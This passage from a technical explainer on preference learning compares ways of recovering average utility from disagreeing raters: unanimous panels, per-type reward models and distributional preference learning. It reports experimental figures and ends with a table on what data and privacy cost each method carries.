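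An exact method exists if a developer can get one label from every type of rater on each pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, with everyone's β equal to 1, the probability that all types pick A, divided by the probability that all pick B, is

e^(sum of the types' reward gaps).

Dividing the log-odds of A among unanimous panels by the number of types therefore gives exactly the average gap. In the poem example, a panel of ten would have three people who prefer A by 4 and seven who prefer B by 1. Unanimous panels favour A 148 times as often as B. The natural logarithm of 148 is about 5, and a tenth of that is the correct average of +0.5. But only about one panel in 10,000 is unanimous.

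Shirali and colleagues prove that a broad class of methods cannot avoid this waste. If there are more than three types and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, any loss that trains the language model directly and reaches the best policy with enough data must ignore every panel whose members disagree. The theorem covers losses that depend on the prompt and answers only through the probabilities that the trained and starting models assign to those answers.

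They tested the unanimous-panel method on the simulated users who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Agreement with average utility rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. To get enough data, they asked the simulated users about each pair repeatedly until all three agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

A developer could avoid the waste by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their scores. This uses every label, but the developer must know each rater's type and must train and store several models. Averaging the scores also requires a common unit of utility, which rater identifiers don't provide.

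### A spread of scores without rater identities

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023, tries to detect disagreement from anonymous labels. Its reward model gives each answer a range of possible values instead of a single score. In one version the range is a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation, and the loss on a label is

−log Φ((mean of chosen − mean of rejected) / √(sum of their variances)),

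where Φ is an S-shaped curve much like σ. A second version divides the scale into evenly spaced values and gives each a probability.

The spread of an answer's values affects its results against different competitors. If an answer beats excellent competitors 40% of the time but poor ones only 60% of the time, a wide range of values explains this better than a single middling score. The model can't separate disagreement between people from wavering by individuals. It also treats the values of two answers as independent, so it can't represent a pattern such as people who love long summaries disliking short ones. The mean it estimates for each answer equals the answer's average utility only if these assumptions about the distribution of people's values are right.

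Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset in which raters judged some answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They measured how much of the variation in value the answers themselves explained:

explained variance = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within an answer).

| Training labels | Bell-curve version | Evenly spaced values |
|---|---|---|
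| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Explained variance was lowest for the combined labels in both versions, so the method detected that something was missing from the data. The values are comparable only within a version, because 0.53 came from mixed instructions in one version and from a single instruction in the other. A developer with one dataset therefore could not use the value alone as a warning sign.

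The spread can also make a reward model more cautious. The researchers tested how often reward models preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers. An ordinary model trained on the combined labels did so 25.1% of the time. A model with evenly spaced values did so 13.4% of the time when the researchers ranked answers by the bottom 1% of each range. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

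The hidden difference in this test was between two sets of instructions, which is probably easier to detect than a difference in taste among people following the same instructions. The 2026 work on diffusion reward models described earlier is closer to the harder case because it compares the predicted range of rewards with actual disagreement among raters.

### Data and privacy

The methods estimate different things, and those that use the least personal information generally rely on stronger assumptions.

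| Method | Estimand | Information about raters | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate β for each rater | Shared reward gaps, up to a common factor | An identifier on every label | Enough labels to estimate each β |
| β predicted from profiles | The same | Personal characteristics, some of them sensitive | Few labels per rater, but many raters |
| β adjusted for bias | The choice people would make without the bias | None | A judge's verdict on every label, plus about 20 checked examples per bias |
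| Calibrated scales | The score each rater would give | A lasting identifier | At least five numerical ratings per rater |
| Two comparisons per rater | The mix of tastes in the pool | A link between two labels | Many raters |
| Paired-label correction | An approximation to average utility | A link between two labels | Enough linked labels to predict joint choices |
| Unanimous panels | Average utility across types | Each rater's type | One label per type on every pair, most of which go unused |
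| Distributional preference learning | The range of values for each answer | None | Many comparisons with varied competitors |

A long record of someone's choices on political, medical or religious questions can reveal a lot about them, even without a name attached. Two-label methods reduce this risk, because a developer could give each pair of labels a new random identifier and never assemble a full record for anyone. Calibration can't work this way, because the developer has to recognise a rater to apply the right slope and offset to their next score.
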